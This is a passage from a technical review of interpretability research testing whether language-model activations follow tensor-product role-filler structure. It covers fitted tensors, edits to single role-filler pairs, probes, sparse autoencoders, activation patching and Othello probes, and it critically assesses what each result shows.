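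A standard Transformer can keep each letter in its own vector, so approximating it does not test how a network packs several letters into one vector. The second kind, a "bottleneck" Transformer, has a decoder that can read only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

With bidirectional roles, mean substitution accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 for the other, the bottleneck Transformer that reversed lists. The neighbour scheme always did worse, although it has 729 roles rather than 21 and therefore many more parameters to fit. So having more roles cannot by itself explain the good fits.

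Sorting was again the exception. A bag-of-words scheme gave a reasonable fit, and no scheme exceeded 0.871 for the standard Transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sorting networks may have only a rough role-filler structure or combine several kinds of role.

### Full stops in seven language models

In the large language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, each token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the first token whose activation can reflect the complete sentence. They examined the full stop's activation at five layers in each of seven models, after three kinds of text: lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and longer sentences with varied grammar.

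Language models have no component that reconstructs a sentence from the activation at its full stop, so McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders to do this and used them to measure substitution accuracy. Given real activations, the decoders reconstructed every simple sentence word for word, and typically did the same for more than 85 per cent of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences.

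The fitted tensors matched this performance on lists when the roles were bidirectional. A scheme in which each noun's role was the preceding noun did substantially worse, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had 12. For simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect accuracy.

For complex sentences, bidirectional roles fit clearly better than grammatical ones. This might have been because the decoders had learned to write out words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce grammatical parses instead, but bidirectional roles still fit better. These models seem to store mainly word order, at least at the full stop.

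### Fitted vectors that decode better than real ones

On complex sentences, the decoders were often much more accurate with fitted vectors than with the real activations they had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.96 with fitted vectors and 0.71 with real activations.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real activations have only an approximate role-filler structure, while the fitted vectors follow it exactly. The decoder learns to rely on this structure and makes mistakes where an activation departs from it. McCoy and colleagues connect this to *limitivism*, Smolensky's 1988 position that neural networks approach symbolic systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

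A fitted approximation can be decoded more accurately than the activations it was fitted to. Suppose a decoder accepts a word when its reading for that word exceeds 1/2. In one sentence, the word contributes 1 to the reading and something else in the activation contributes −0.6, so the reading is 0.4 and the decoder misses the word. If the other contribution varies between sentences in ways the role-filler pairs don't predict, the fit averages it out and gives a reading close to 1, so the decoder accepts the word.

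The fit also has an advantage over the real activation because DISCOVER calculates each fitted vector from the correct words and positions, which can restore information that the language model has made less distinct. The comparison is good evidence that the decoder relies on a sum of role-filler terms, but weaker evidence about the remainder. The remainder interferes with this decoder but may be useful to GPT-OSS for purposes other than recalling the sentence. McCoy and colleagues leave that possibility open and suggest that departures from the role-filler sum might help networks combine systematic rules with looser statistical knowledge.

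### GPT-OSS on six tasks

The decoders for full stops were new networks, so those results can't show that a language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS on fitted vectors and checked the model's own answers. The tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 \* 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting a sentence in the passive, in the present tense, or as a question.

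They fitted a separate tensor equation to each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers, then replaced the activations at every layer for every token in the part of the prompt that varied between examples. The fixed instructions kept their real activations, and the model generated its answer as usual.

In the most successful role scheme, each activation is modeled as storing its own token and all earlier ones. Each role is a pair of positions, one for the stored token and one for the token whose activation stores it. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "poet" stores "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at object noun". The positions are defined for each task. In a program, one might be "second letter of the list x".

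With these roles, GPT-OSS came close to its normal accuracy on all six tasks. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each activation held only its own token did worse, as did schemes based only on word order. The best scheme had more roles than the word-order scheme in five tasks but fewer in syllogisms (1,772 against 1,956).

These roles include a good deal of analysis done by hand. In arithmetic, they record which operators have already appeared, which could give GPT-OSS a parse it would otherwise have to work out. However, the fit is optimized only to match activations, so such details improve it only if the real activations vary with them. Also, a sum with a separate term for each number would not normally contain the product of two numbers, so GPT-OSS presumably still had to do the multiplication while generating its answer.

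### Editing bound pairs

Replacing whole activations does not establish that the individual pairs inside them matter. Soulos and colleagues had tested this on SCAN by editing one pair at a time. To change a filler from f to g in role r, one computes

h′ = h − W vec(f rᵀ) + W vec(g rᵀ)

The edit changes only the pair's contribution to h and leaves the rest as the network produced it. Every entry of the vector usually changes, because the pair's contribution is spread across the entries.

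McCoy and colleagues applied the same method to their own networks. Edits to the small list networks almost always succeeded, and edits to full stops succeeded nearly as often as the decoders' accuracy allowed. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 kinds of edit with 100 examples each, and the mean success rate was 90.3 per cent. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 \* −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time.

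Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. The table gives examples of both types.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one letter in a Python list | 0.99 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
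| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

Each edit changed the activations of the target word and of all later tokens that should store it. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the word's own activation, edits to fillers generally worked almost as well, but edits to roles were much less successful. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's activation and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

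Moving an adjective changes both its position in the sentence and its grammatical role, so an edit might work by changing position alone. To check, McCoy and colleagues found pairs of edits that move the adjective between the same two positions but change its grammatical role in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the subject's prepositional phrase to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same three-word shift takes it from the object to the object's prepositional phrase.

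They then applied each edit to the other sentence. If only word order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. Matching edits succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time. Mismatched edits almost always failed when the sentences had prepositional phrases, but with relative clauses their success rate reached 61 per cent in one case. Grammar therefore matters to these edits, although word order may play a part in some.

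### Predicting withheld pairs

Substitutions and edits can both succeed in a network that gives each role-filler pair its own direction, unrelated to the others. For example, one can subtract the direction for "polite as object adjective" and add the direction for "polite as subject adjective" even if the two have nothing in common.

DISCOVER can also fit such a network, because W becomes a list of separate directions if every filler and every role has its own dimension. The fits to the lists of nouns used vectors large enough for this, with 300 entries per filler and 100 per role.

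Only a systematic scheme provides vectors for role-filler pairs that are absent from the data, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the fits with certain pairs left out. In one case, the data had no lists with C as the third letter, though it did include lists with C in other positions and other letters in third place.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a six-letter list contains three withheld pairs. Even without systematic binding, a fit might convey the positions of the other three letters and the identities of the three letters in the withheld pairs. The best strategy would then be to guess the order of those three, which succeeds one time in 3! = 6. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. With one pair it equals 1, because only one letter and one place are left, so the test is informative only with two or more pairs. Success by chance becomes less likely as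 n grows.

McCoy and colleagues built two encoders with known structure to confirm that the test can tell the two kinds of code apart. One used a tensor product with random vectors, and the other assigned a random direction to each role-filler pair. Decoders trained on either encoder copied lists with over 99 per cent accuracy, and DISCOVER fitted both encoders well on familiar pairs. On withheld pairs, the fit remained accurate for the tensor product encoder but failed completely for the other.

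When the test uses sentences, word order might give the fit information about the missing pair. This could happen if "doctor" never appears as a subject but does appear in another role at the same distance from the start of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed sentence template, so that withholding a noun from a grammatical role also withheld it from the corresponding position.

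They also had to discourage the fit from learning a list of separate directions when a more economical solution was available. They did so by adding a penalty to the squared error. For filler vectors f₁, f₂, and so on, it is

λ · (sum over dimensions k of √(f₁ₖ² + f₂ₖ² + …))

with a matching term for the roles. A dimension adds nothing to the penalty only if every vector has a zero there, so the fit tends to abandon dimensions that it doesn't need. McCoy and colleagues chose λ using one group of withheld pairs and tested on another. For full stops in three language models, accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The baseline there is 1/120, or about 0.008.

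The same activations can pass or fail depending on how the fit is trained, so a low score may come from a poor fit even when the code is systematic. A high score is more informative, because a penalty cannot make the fit predict the vector of a role-filler pair that is unrelated to the others.

For the small list networks, eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture scored well above the baseline when more pairs were withheld, although scores sometimes varied widely between repeated fits. The exception was the standard Transformer that interleaved lists. It had scored 1.0 on the pairs used to choose λ, so the problem may affect only some letters or positions. The fits for full stops passed in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some of them. The fits for GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks. Zhang and McCoy also found in their own smaller experiment that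 fits extended to withheld pairs.

The fit failed only on arithmetic. On the examples used to choose λ, which had two withheld pairs, accuracy was 0.08 without the penalty and 0.43 with it, still below the baseline of 0.5. The fit may have had too few fillers. McCoy and colleagues withheld three of the ten digits from each position, which left seven for learning how that position transforms a digit. The fit to noun lists, by contrast, had 280 of the 300 nouns in every position. If the digit vectors span more than seven dimensions, seven examples cannot determine how a position transforms the other three digits. Another possibility is that GPT-OSS encodes numbers in some other way. The arithmetic edits had a high success rate, but they used pairs that the fit had seen, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

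Systematic vectors do not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues withheld role-filler pairs only when fitting the tensor model, and the network had already been trained on all kinds of lists or text. Other researchers have found that networks often make errors on a word such as "hedgehog" as an object if it appeared only as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations that occur in its training data. They compare this with older models that store one vector per word in a table. In those models, "king" − "man" + "woman" may come close to "queen", but if "queen" never occurs in the training text, training never moves its vector to the right place.

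### Limits of a successful fit

In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues supplied every role scheme by hand. They defend this as a way to separate which features a network represents from how it represents them. They wanted to study how, so they chose tasks in which the features were fairly clear. The SCAN results suggest that the roles can sometimes be learned, but nobody can write down a complete scheme for ordinary text in advance.

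A good fit also does not identify the roles a network uses, because a richer scheme can fit a network that uses a simpler one. Bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left. Likewise, the fits to GPT-OSS used the same role scheme at all 25 layers, although different layers probably store different parts of the information in that scheme. To find the network's own scheme, one would have to simplify a successful fit until any further simplification reduced its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues did not attempt this because they claim only that some role-filler structure fits.

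The binding operation remains equally uncertain, because convolution and elementwise multiplication are special cases of the fitted equation. McCoy and colleagues accept this, claiming only that binding is multiplicative and that the results are then added. They don't claim that a network ever calculates a tensor product. Their equation describes the finished activation, not how the layers of a Transformer produce it.

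The evidence also comes from a narrow range of inputs. A short conventional program could solve each of the 2026 tasks, and the sentences came from artificial grammars with small vocabularies. The earlier fits to encodings of naturally occurring sentences used models that are now old, and a bag of words did almost as well as any structure. It is still unknown whether a current language model's activations for ordinary prose would fit any better.

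## Probes and sparse autoencoders as unbinding

Most researchers study activations with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and patches rather than fitted tensors. If an activation has the form h = W vec(M) + b, the fitted vectors should determine the results of those tools. Zhang and McCoy derived each tool from this equation, built it from fitted vectors, and compared it with the standard version.

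### A probe built from a fitted tensor

If a method such as DISCOVER has supplied W, b, the filler vectors and the role vectors, we can find the filler in role j of an activation h. As before, we unbind by subtracting b, multiplying by W⁺ (a regularised inverse of W) and applying the dual vector uⱼ. We then take the dot product of the result with each filler vector and choose the filler with the highest score.

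Everything before the final choice is linear, so it reduces to one matrix and one offset:

W_probe = F (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺  and  b_probe = −W_probe b

The rows of F are the filler vectors, and (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) applies the dual uⱼ to the stacked columns of M. Their product is an ordinary linear probe with one row of weights for each possible filler.

If W is the identity matrix and b is zero in the earlier example, the activation for "cats chase dogs" is the stacked tensor (2.2, 2, 0.6, 1.6, 0, 0.8). Cats is (1, 2, 0) and the dual for subject is (1, −0.75), so the weights for cats as subject are (1, 2, 0, −0.75, −1.5, 0). Their dot product with the activation is 5. The weights for dogs as subject, (2, 0, 1, −1.5, 0, −0.75), give 2, so the probe correctly picks cats. For "dogs chase cats" the scores are reversed.

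The wrong word scores 2 because that is the dot product of the cats and dogs vectors. The dual has already removed crosstalk from the object. A long filler vector can even score higher than the correct one. For example, a word with the vector (2, 3, 0) would score 8 when the subject is cats, unless one first scales all the fillers to the same length, as Zhang and McCoy allow.

The constructed probes for subject and object share F and W⁺ and differ only in the dual. Separately trained probes have no such link built in. The construction involves no further training, but it depends on labels, because the fit used the correct filler for every role in every example.

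### Tests on lists and sentences

Zhang and McCoy first tested constructed probes on recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. They used a simple recurrent network (RNN) and two kinds with gates that control what the network keeps, the GRU and the LSTM. The table gives their average result over the six positions and the lowest result for any position. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

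| Network and task | Trained probes, mean (%) | Constructed probes, mean (%) | Trained, lowest (%) | Constructed, lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, copy | 99.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 93.2 |
| RNN, reverse | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| GRU, copy | 98.1 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| GRU, reverse | 89.1 | 86.0 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| LSTM, copy | 92.8 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| LSTM, reverse | 83.0 | 81.5 | 65.9 | 63.5 |

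On average, the constructed probes score close to the trained ones, and they mostly do badly in the same positions. The constructed probe was clearly better in one case, the first number in the reversing LSTM, where it scored 75.6 per cent and the trained probe scored 65.9. The trained probe may not have reached its best weights, or the constructed probe may have had more information available, because the LSTM fit covers two state vectors instead of one.

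The constructed probe performs unbinding, so its accuracy measures how well unbinding works on real activations. For the first number in the reversing GRU, it returns the wrong filler 43 per cent of the time, even though the same fit has a substitution accuracy of 99.96 per cent. Zhang and McCoy count such cases in favour of tensors, which can describe an activation that linear probes cannot fully read.

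That argument has a gap, because the tensor equation is linear in the bindings. If it held exactly, and W kept the bindings separate, a linear probe would make no mistakes. The GRU is wide enough to keep all 120 possible bindings separate. The probe's errors more likely come from the 7 per cent of the variance that the fit leaves out. If the first number's binding is small compared with this remainder, a linear probe could misread it while the GRU's decoder, which is nonlinear and works one number at a time, still gets it right. In that case, the fit would capture the information the decoder uses, but exact unbinding from the real activation would fail.

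For sentences, Zhang and McCoy used the template "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs, which gives 29,645 sentences. They fitted tensors to the single vector that each of three embedding models produces for a sentence, and to the final-layer activations of three language models at the full stop.

| Model | Type | Variance explained by the fit (R²) |
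|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.940 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.644 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.742 |

Only three words vary in these sentences, so almost everything that varies in the activation must depend on those words. The fit can assign any vector to each word in each role, but it only adds these vectors together, so it can't express effects that depend on combinations of words, such as an effect of "linguist" that changes with the verb. Such effects probably account for the 26 to 36 per cent of variance that the language models' fits leave unexplained.

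This made the probes only slightly worse. The largest gap was in ModernBERT, where the constructed subject probe scored 89.6 per cent and the trained one 99.3. In the two other models for which Zhang and McCoy list exact figures, no constructed probe scored more than 1.6 percentage points below its trained counterpart.

High accuracy here supports the claim that the words' contributions are additive, but it is weak evidence about whether roles share filler vectors. The fits had 128 or 256 filler dimensions for 82 words and four role dimensions for three roles, which is enough to give every word–role pair its own unrelated direction.

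A stronger test is to withhold some role-filler pairs from the fit. Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position, then predicted the embeddings of sentences containing at least one missing pair. The average R² was 0.951, compared with 0.973 for new sentences without such pairs. For the number lists, they withheld one number from each position. Substitution accuracy on lists with a withheld pair stayed at 100 per cent for the simple recurrent networks, but was 95 to 96 per cent for the LSTMs and as low as 82 per cent for a GRU. The fits generalized least well to new pairs for the gated networks, whose activations were also the hardest to unbind.

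### An autoencoder feature for one pair

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adding an offset and applying a ReLU. For the feature "filler f in role j", Zhang and McCoy used the weights and offset

d = (W⁺)ᵀ (uⱼ ⊗ f)  and  c = −d·b

where uⱼ ⊗ f stands for the entries of f uⱼᵀ stacked into one list. The value d·h + c is then the dot product of f with the filler recovered from role j. These weights are just one row of the constructed probe. In the example, the feature for cats as subject has the weights (1, 2, 0, −0.75, −1.5, 0) and takes the value 5 when cats is the subject.

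They built one feature for each of the 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs (159 features), and used the pseudoinverse of the encoder as the decoder. They compared this constructed autoencoder with two trained kinds. The top-k kind keeps only the k largest feature values and learns its features without labels. The supervised kind also gets a training signal that ties each feature to one word in one role.

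*Feature quality* is the probability that a feature has a higher value on a random sentence with its word–role pair than on a random sentence without it. A useless feature scores 50 per cent. Each cell in the table gives the reconstruction R², then the average feature quality.

| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980; 72.5% | 0.968; 100.0% | 0.929; 99.8% |
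| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989; 92.6% | 0.987; 97.3% | 0.968; 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979; 80.8% | 0.965; 99.4% | 0.916; 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971; 94.1% | 0.998; 99.8% | 0.993; 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984; 94.0% | 0.989; 99.9% | 0.982; 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990; 97.9% | 0.991; 99.5% | 0.985; 99.9% |

The top-k autoencoder for ModernBERT reconstructs the activations very well, but its features match the intended pairs poorly. Its training doesn't reward that match. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the usual objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular structure.

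The constructed features are nearly perfect for five models but reach only 94.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A given occupation is the subject of about one sentence in 77, and at 94.9 per cent, about four of the other 76 sentences would typically score higher than the right one. The supervised autoencoder reached 99.8 per cent on the same activations, so a good linear reading exists. The weakness must come from the fit or from the approximate inverse of W, and Zhang and McCoy do not say which.

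A constructed autoencoder can have a much higher R² than the tensor fit it was built from, because it starts from the activation itself, whereas the fit has to predict the activation from three words. For Qwen3-8B, the fit explains 70.5 per cent of the variance and the autoencoder explains 99.3 per cent. Without the ReLU, an autoencoder whose decoder is the pseudoinverse of its encoder would project the activation onto the space spanned by the 159 sets of weights. A high R² for the autoencoder therefore shows that most of the variance lies in that space, including variance that no sum of role-filler terms would predict.

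Nothing in the construction makes the feature activations sparse, either. When cats is the subject, the feature for dogs as subject still has the value 2, and the ReLU removes only negative values. The construction does explain how an autoencoder can find separate features for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" when both come from one filler vector. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted these "echo" features.

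### Patching as a difference of two bindings

*Activation patching* tests whether an activation affects a network's output. A researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes to the first prompt's answer. Zhang and McCoy used pairs such as

"the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the"

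and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". The right continuations are "linguist" and "actor".

If both activations are tensor product representations with the same roles, all their terms cancel except those for the subject:

h_linguist − h_actor = W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) r_subjectᵀ)

A researcher can therefore calculate the patch by adding this difference to h_actor, without running the network on the first prompt. McCoy and colleagues used the same calculation to edit single pairs.

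The same cancellation explains additive analogies, which apply the shift between one pair of sentences to another pair. In ModernBERT embeddings, the shifts for analogous pairs had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the shift calculated from the fit.

For patching, Zhang and McCoy fitted tensors at every layer of the three language models and compared the two methods at all 14 token positions in each layer. They scored each patch by how far it restored the answer from the first prompt.

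| Model | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

Much of this agreement follows from the fixed template. The first token is "the" in both prompts, so its activation is the same and neither patch changes anything. In a language model, the activation at the second token depends only on "the" and the occupation. If each occupation is a single token, that position has only 77 possible activations in each layer, and a table of 77 vectors would give a perfect patch. These early positions matter a great deal because patches at the subject have the largest effect in the early layers.

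In later layers the effect moves to the final token, whose activation can depend on all three words. A match there is informative because it means changing the subject shifts the activation in nearly the same way across different verbs and objects, at least in the respects that determine the answer. The match is also causal evidence, since adding the calculated difference changes what the model does next.

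Like the earlier edits to single pairs, the match does not show that roles share filler vectors, because a separate direction for each occupation as subject would produce the same patches. It also does not show that the fit would work in sentences with a different structure. McCoy and colleagues' edits to programs, arithmetic and more varied sentences are better evidence on that point.

### Factoring the Othello probes

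The constructed probes come from a model that predicts activations from roles and fillers. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) worked in the other direction and trained a probe with a built-in tensor structure.

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer network of width 512 that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million records of Othello games. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a disc belonging to the player to move, or hold one belonging to the opponent. The linear probes that read the board from the network with 99 per cent accuracy use 64 × 3 = 192 directions, which the probe training treats as unrelated.

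Their tensor probe instead learns one vector rₛ for each square, one vector f_c for each of the three states, which the paper calls colours, and a linear map from the activation to a grid B. The score for colour c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c

The square vectors act as unbinding vectors because the probe multiplies the grid by them to read out a colour. With 52-entry square vectors and two-entry colour vectors, the probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

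With 64 entries per square vector, the factorisation would not restrict the probe. Each square vector could have a single 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so each square would have its own row of B, with unrestricted weights. Two colour dimensions are enough for three colours because adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Any set of 192 linear probes can therefore take this form. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained the 64-dimensional version, its directions were almost identical to those of the separately trained linear probes.

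Because the vectors for the 64 squares have only 52 entries each, they must satisfy at least 12 independent linear relations. The weights for the squares must satisfy the same relations for every colour, which is the restriction that dependent roles place on the matrices for each position. Separate linear probes don't have this restriction. In a version with 56 dimensions, the directions were still close to those of the linear probes.

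However, the totals overstate the saving in parameters. The linear probes also need only two directions per square to make the same predictions, which takes 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. Compared with that, the tensor probe saves about 14 per cent rather than 42.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also tested whether the 192 directions are simply easy to compress. They used the singular value decomposition, which gives the best approximation of the directions as weighted sums of k shared directions. At k = 80, this approximation has about as many parameters as the tensor probe, but its accuracy was only 85 per cent. It reached 99 per cent at k = 120, with about 50 per cent more parameters.

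This comparison favours the tensor probe in two ways. Although the probes are the same size, the tensor probe has a higher maximum rank: its directions can span 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, while those of the compressed linear probes can span only 80. The tensor probe was also trained to classify squares, while the decomposition only approximates the weights of probes that were already trained. A low-rank probe trained from the start with 104 shared directions would be a fairer comparison.

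One experiment tested whether OthelloGPT uses these directions by flipping or removing discs in the network's representation of the board. The tensor version of the edit swaps one binding by adding rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ to B, and maps this change back to the activation with a pseudoinverse. The network's predicted moves were then compared with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors fell almost to zero, even after several edits at once. Edits with the ordinary linear directions did equally well, so the test confirms that both methods find directions the network uses, but does not favour the factored form.

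For their random-coding baseline, they assigned a random vector to each of the 192 square–colour pairs and encoded each real board as the sum of 64 of these vectors. This code is not built from separate square and colour vectors, yet a tensor probe trained on it also reached 99 per cent accuracy.

This is possible because 192 random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. A linear map can send independent vectors to any targets, including the outer products of square and colour vectors, so the probe can create a tensor structure that was absent from the activations. Accurate decoding into tensor form shows that the pairs are linearly readable, which ordinary probes had already shown.

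The learned square vectors provide the evidence for something more. For OthelloGPT, about 60 per cent of a square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares touching it on the board, a much larger share than in the baselines. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variance in the cosines between their vectors. The figure was 24 per cent with random coding, where board geometry comes only from the pattern of discs in real games, and 3 per cent for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen colours.

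A change of coordinates can alter the angles between role vectors without changing any prediction, so these cosines are not a fixed property of OthelloGPT. Still, the same training procedure produced a much more board-like arrangement from OthelloGPT's activations than from random codes. This suggests that the network's directions for neighbouring squares are related, but not that the network multiplies square vectors by colour vectors.

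Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg claim only that OthelloGPT's linear directions have a shared factorisation. They do not claim that the network performs tensor products or has separate components for squares and colours. They had to specify squares and colours in advance, and they did not study how the network computes or uses the board state.

### Decoding into a chosen code

Probing can also translate activations into a binding scheme that the researcher designed from scratch. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) did this for six language models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters.

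They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1, and used Gayler's elementwise multiplication for binding. The inputs were analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso" with the last word removed. The target code for this example is

denmark\*krone + mexico\*peso

with every entry rounded to 1 or −1.

For each analogy, they took the last token's activations from the second half of the layers, grouped them into five clusters and summed the cluster averages into one vector. They then trained a neural network with tens of millions of weights to turn this vector into the target code. Unbinding the network's output with the vector for Mexico and then applying cleanup should return peso. With a perfect code, the unbound vector would have a cosine of about 0.5 with peso and close to zero with unrelated concepts.

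On new analogies in the training format, the average cosine between predicted and target codes was 0.88, and 93 per cent of entries had the right sign. With shuffled input vectors as a baseline, Bronzini and colleagues still got a cosine of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75 per cent. Ties in the rounding probably explain this. The two bindings disagree in about half of their entries, which produces ties. If rounding turns every tie into −1, about three quarters of the target's entries are −1, and a network that always predicted −1 would get the same scores as the baseline.

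The main test used a different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". On average, the probe's top answer was the missing word in 83 per cent of cases, while the language models produced the right next word in only 35 per cent. The gap was widest for Llama 4 Scout, with 87 per cent for the probe and 8 per cent for the model. Llama 4 Scout most often continued with a space, and the right word was among its five most likely tokens in half of the cases. The probe's success also depended on the kind of analogy. In the two models for which Bronzini and colleagues report results by category, the probe found no concept in about 1 per cent of analogies about word endings and 89.5 per cent of those about mathematics.

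These results don't establish that the models encode the answer when they fail to output it, because the reworded analogies used the same word pairs as the training data. The probe could have learned that an activation indicating "Mexico" and "currencies" goes with the code mexico\*peso, even if nothing in the activation stands for peso. Bronzini and colleagues tried to limit such memorisation by including words with several partners. For example, Australia goes with Canberra in one kind of analogy and English in another. But the probe could still memorise these pairs, because the first half of the analogy indicates which kind it is.

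Their two controls do not rule out the possibility that the probe memorised the country–currency pairs. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent with shuffled activations and to 10 per cent when they unbound concepts unrelated to the input. The probe therefore needs real activations and relevant queries, but it would need both even if it had memorised the pairs. Testing it on pairs left out of its training would help to show whether it relies on memorisation.

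Even a probe that passed this test would provide little evidence about the model's own binding operation. Bronzini and colleagues chose the random vectors and the multiplication rule independently of the language models, and the network that connects the models to this encoding is nonlinear. That network could presumably have learned to produce circular convolutions instead, or one arbitrary vector for each pair, because these also depend only on which words are in the analogy.

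*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) generalizes this objection by proving that, without restrictions on the map, nearly any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm. In its experiments, complex maps achieved near-perfect alignment even for networks that could not solve the task. But a map trained on one set of names failed on a different set, so testing on new vocabulary can reveal an alignment that exists only in the map.

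A linear probe is less open to this objection because it can compute much less itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes linear decodability as a plausible sign that later parts of a system can read the information easily, but notes that researchers dispute whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. The random-coding result for Othello illustrates the worry that they are too permissive, since even a linear map produced a tensor structure that the code did not have.

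The Hyperdimensional Probe also maps only from activations to code, so the main experiments could not test whether changing a binding changes the model's output. In a preliminary experiment, Bronzini and colleagues trained a two-way version and used it to switch the language of generated text, for instance from French to Spanish. That version encoded only the language and contained no role-filler pairs. A second application, to questions about Wikipedia articles, also used sums of concepts without binding. The probe's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the target code, compared with 0.24 for shuffled inputs.

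## Overlapping and correlated directions in learned representations

A successful fit is evidence about superposition only if the network had too few dimensions to give every role-filler pair its own orthogonal direction. The table compares the number of pairs with the width in the main fits. The fitted dimensions are the number of entries in each filler vector and each role vector.

| Fit | Source | Roles | Pairs | Fitted dimensions | Width | Pairs per dimension of width |
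|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter lists, small networks | McCoy and colleagues | 21 | 546 | 20 × 20 | 64 | 8.5 |
| Noun lists, seven language models | McCoy and colleagues | 12 | 3,600 | 300 × 100 | 1,600 to 5,376 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Number lists, small networks | Zhang and McCoy | 6 | 120 | 64 × 64 | 256 or 512 | 0.2 or 0.5 |
| Othello boards | Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg | 64 | 192 | 2 × 52 | 512 | 0.4 |
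| Simple sentences, seven language models | McCoy and colleagues | 3 | 176 | 100 × 100 | 1,600 to 5,376 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Simple sentences, three language models | Zhang and McCoy | 3 | 159 | 256 × 4 | 2,880 to 5,120 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The networks in the last four rows have fewer pairs than dimensions, so they could have stored every pair without overlap. OthelloGPT needs even fewer dimensions than its pair count suggests, because every square is in exactly one of three states and all possible boards therefore vary in at most 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions.

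The counts also leave out everything the experimenters did not use. A language model needs directions for many thousands of other words, but words that never appear in a test can't cause crosstalk in it. A probe that reads "linguist as subject" from Zhang and McCoy's sentences has to separate it from only 158 other pairs.

The noun lists come closer to real crowding, but only in two of the seven models. They use 3,600 pairs, while GPT-2-XL has 1,600 dimensions and GPT-OSS has 2,880. The other five models have at least 4,096. By the Welch bound, the coherence of the pair directions must be at least 0.019 in GPT-2-XL and 0.008 in GPT-OSS, both very small. Lists of three, four and five nouns also use different roles, so at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 pairs can occur in lists of any one length, fewer than even GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions.

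The letter networks are the only clearly crowded case. With 546 pairs in 64 dimensions, the coherence must be at least 0.118, but different positions need not interfere with one another. In the perceptrons and recurrent networks, each letter enters as a vector of ten numbers, so six letters take 60 numbers, and a width of 64 can hold them without overlap between positions. The directions for Q and M in first place would then overlap heavily, but neither would add crosstalk to a reading of the other because only one letter can be in first place.

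Overlap causes crosstalk when two role-filler pairs occur together and the readout for one also responds to the other. The number of pairs is therefore only a rough guide to how much crosstalk to expect.

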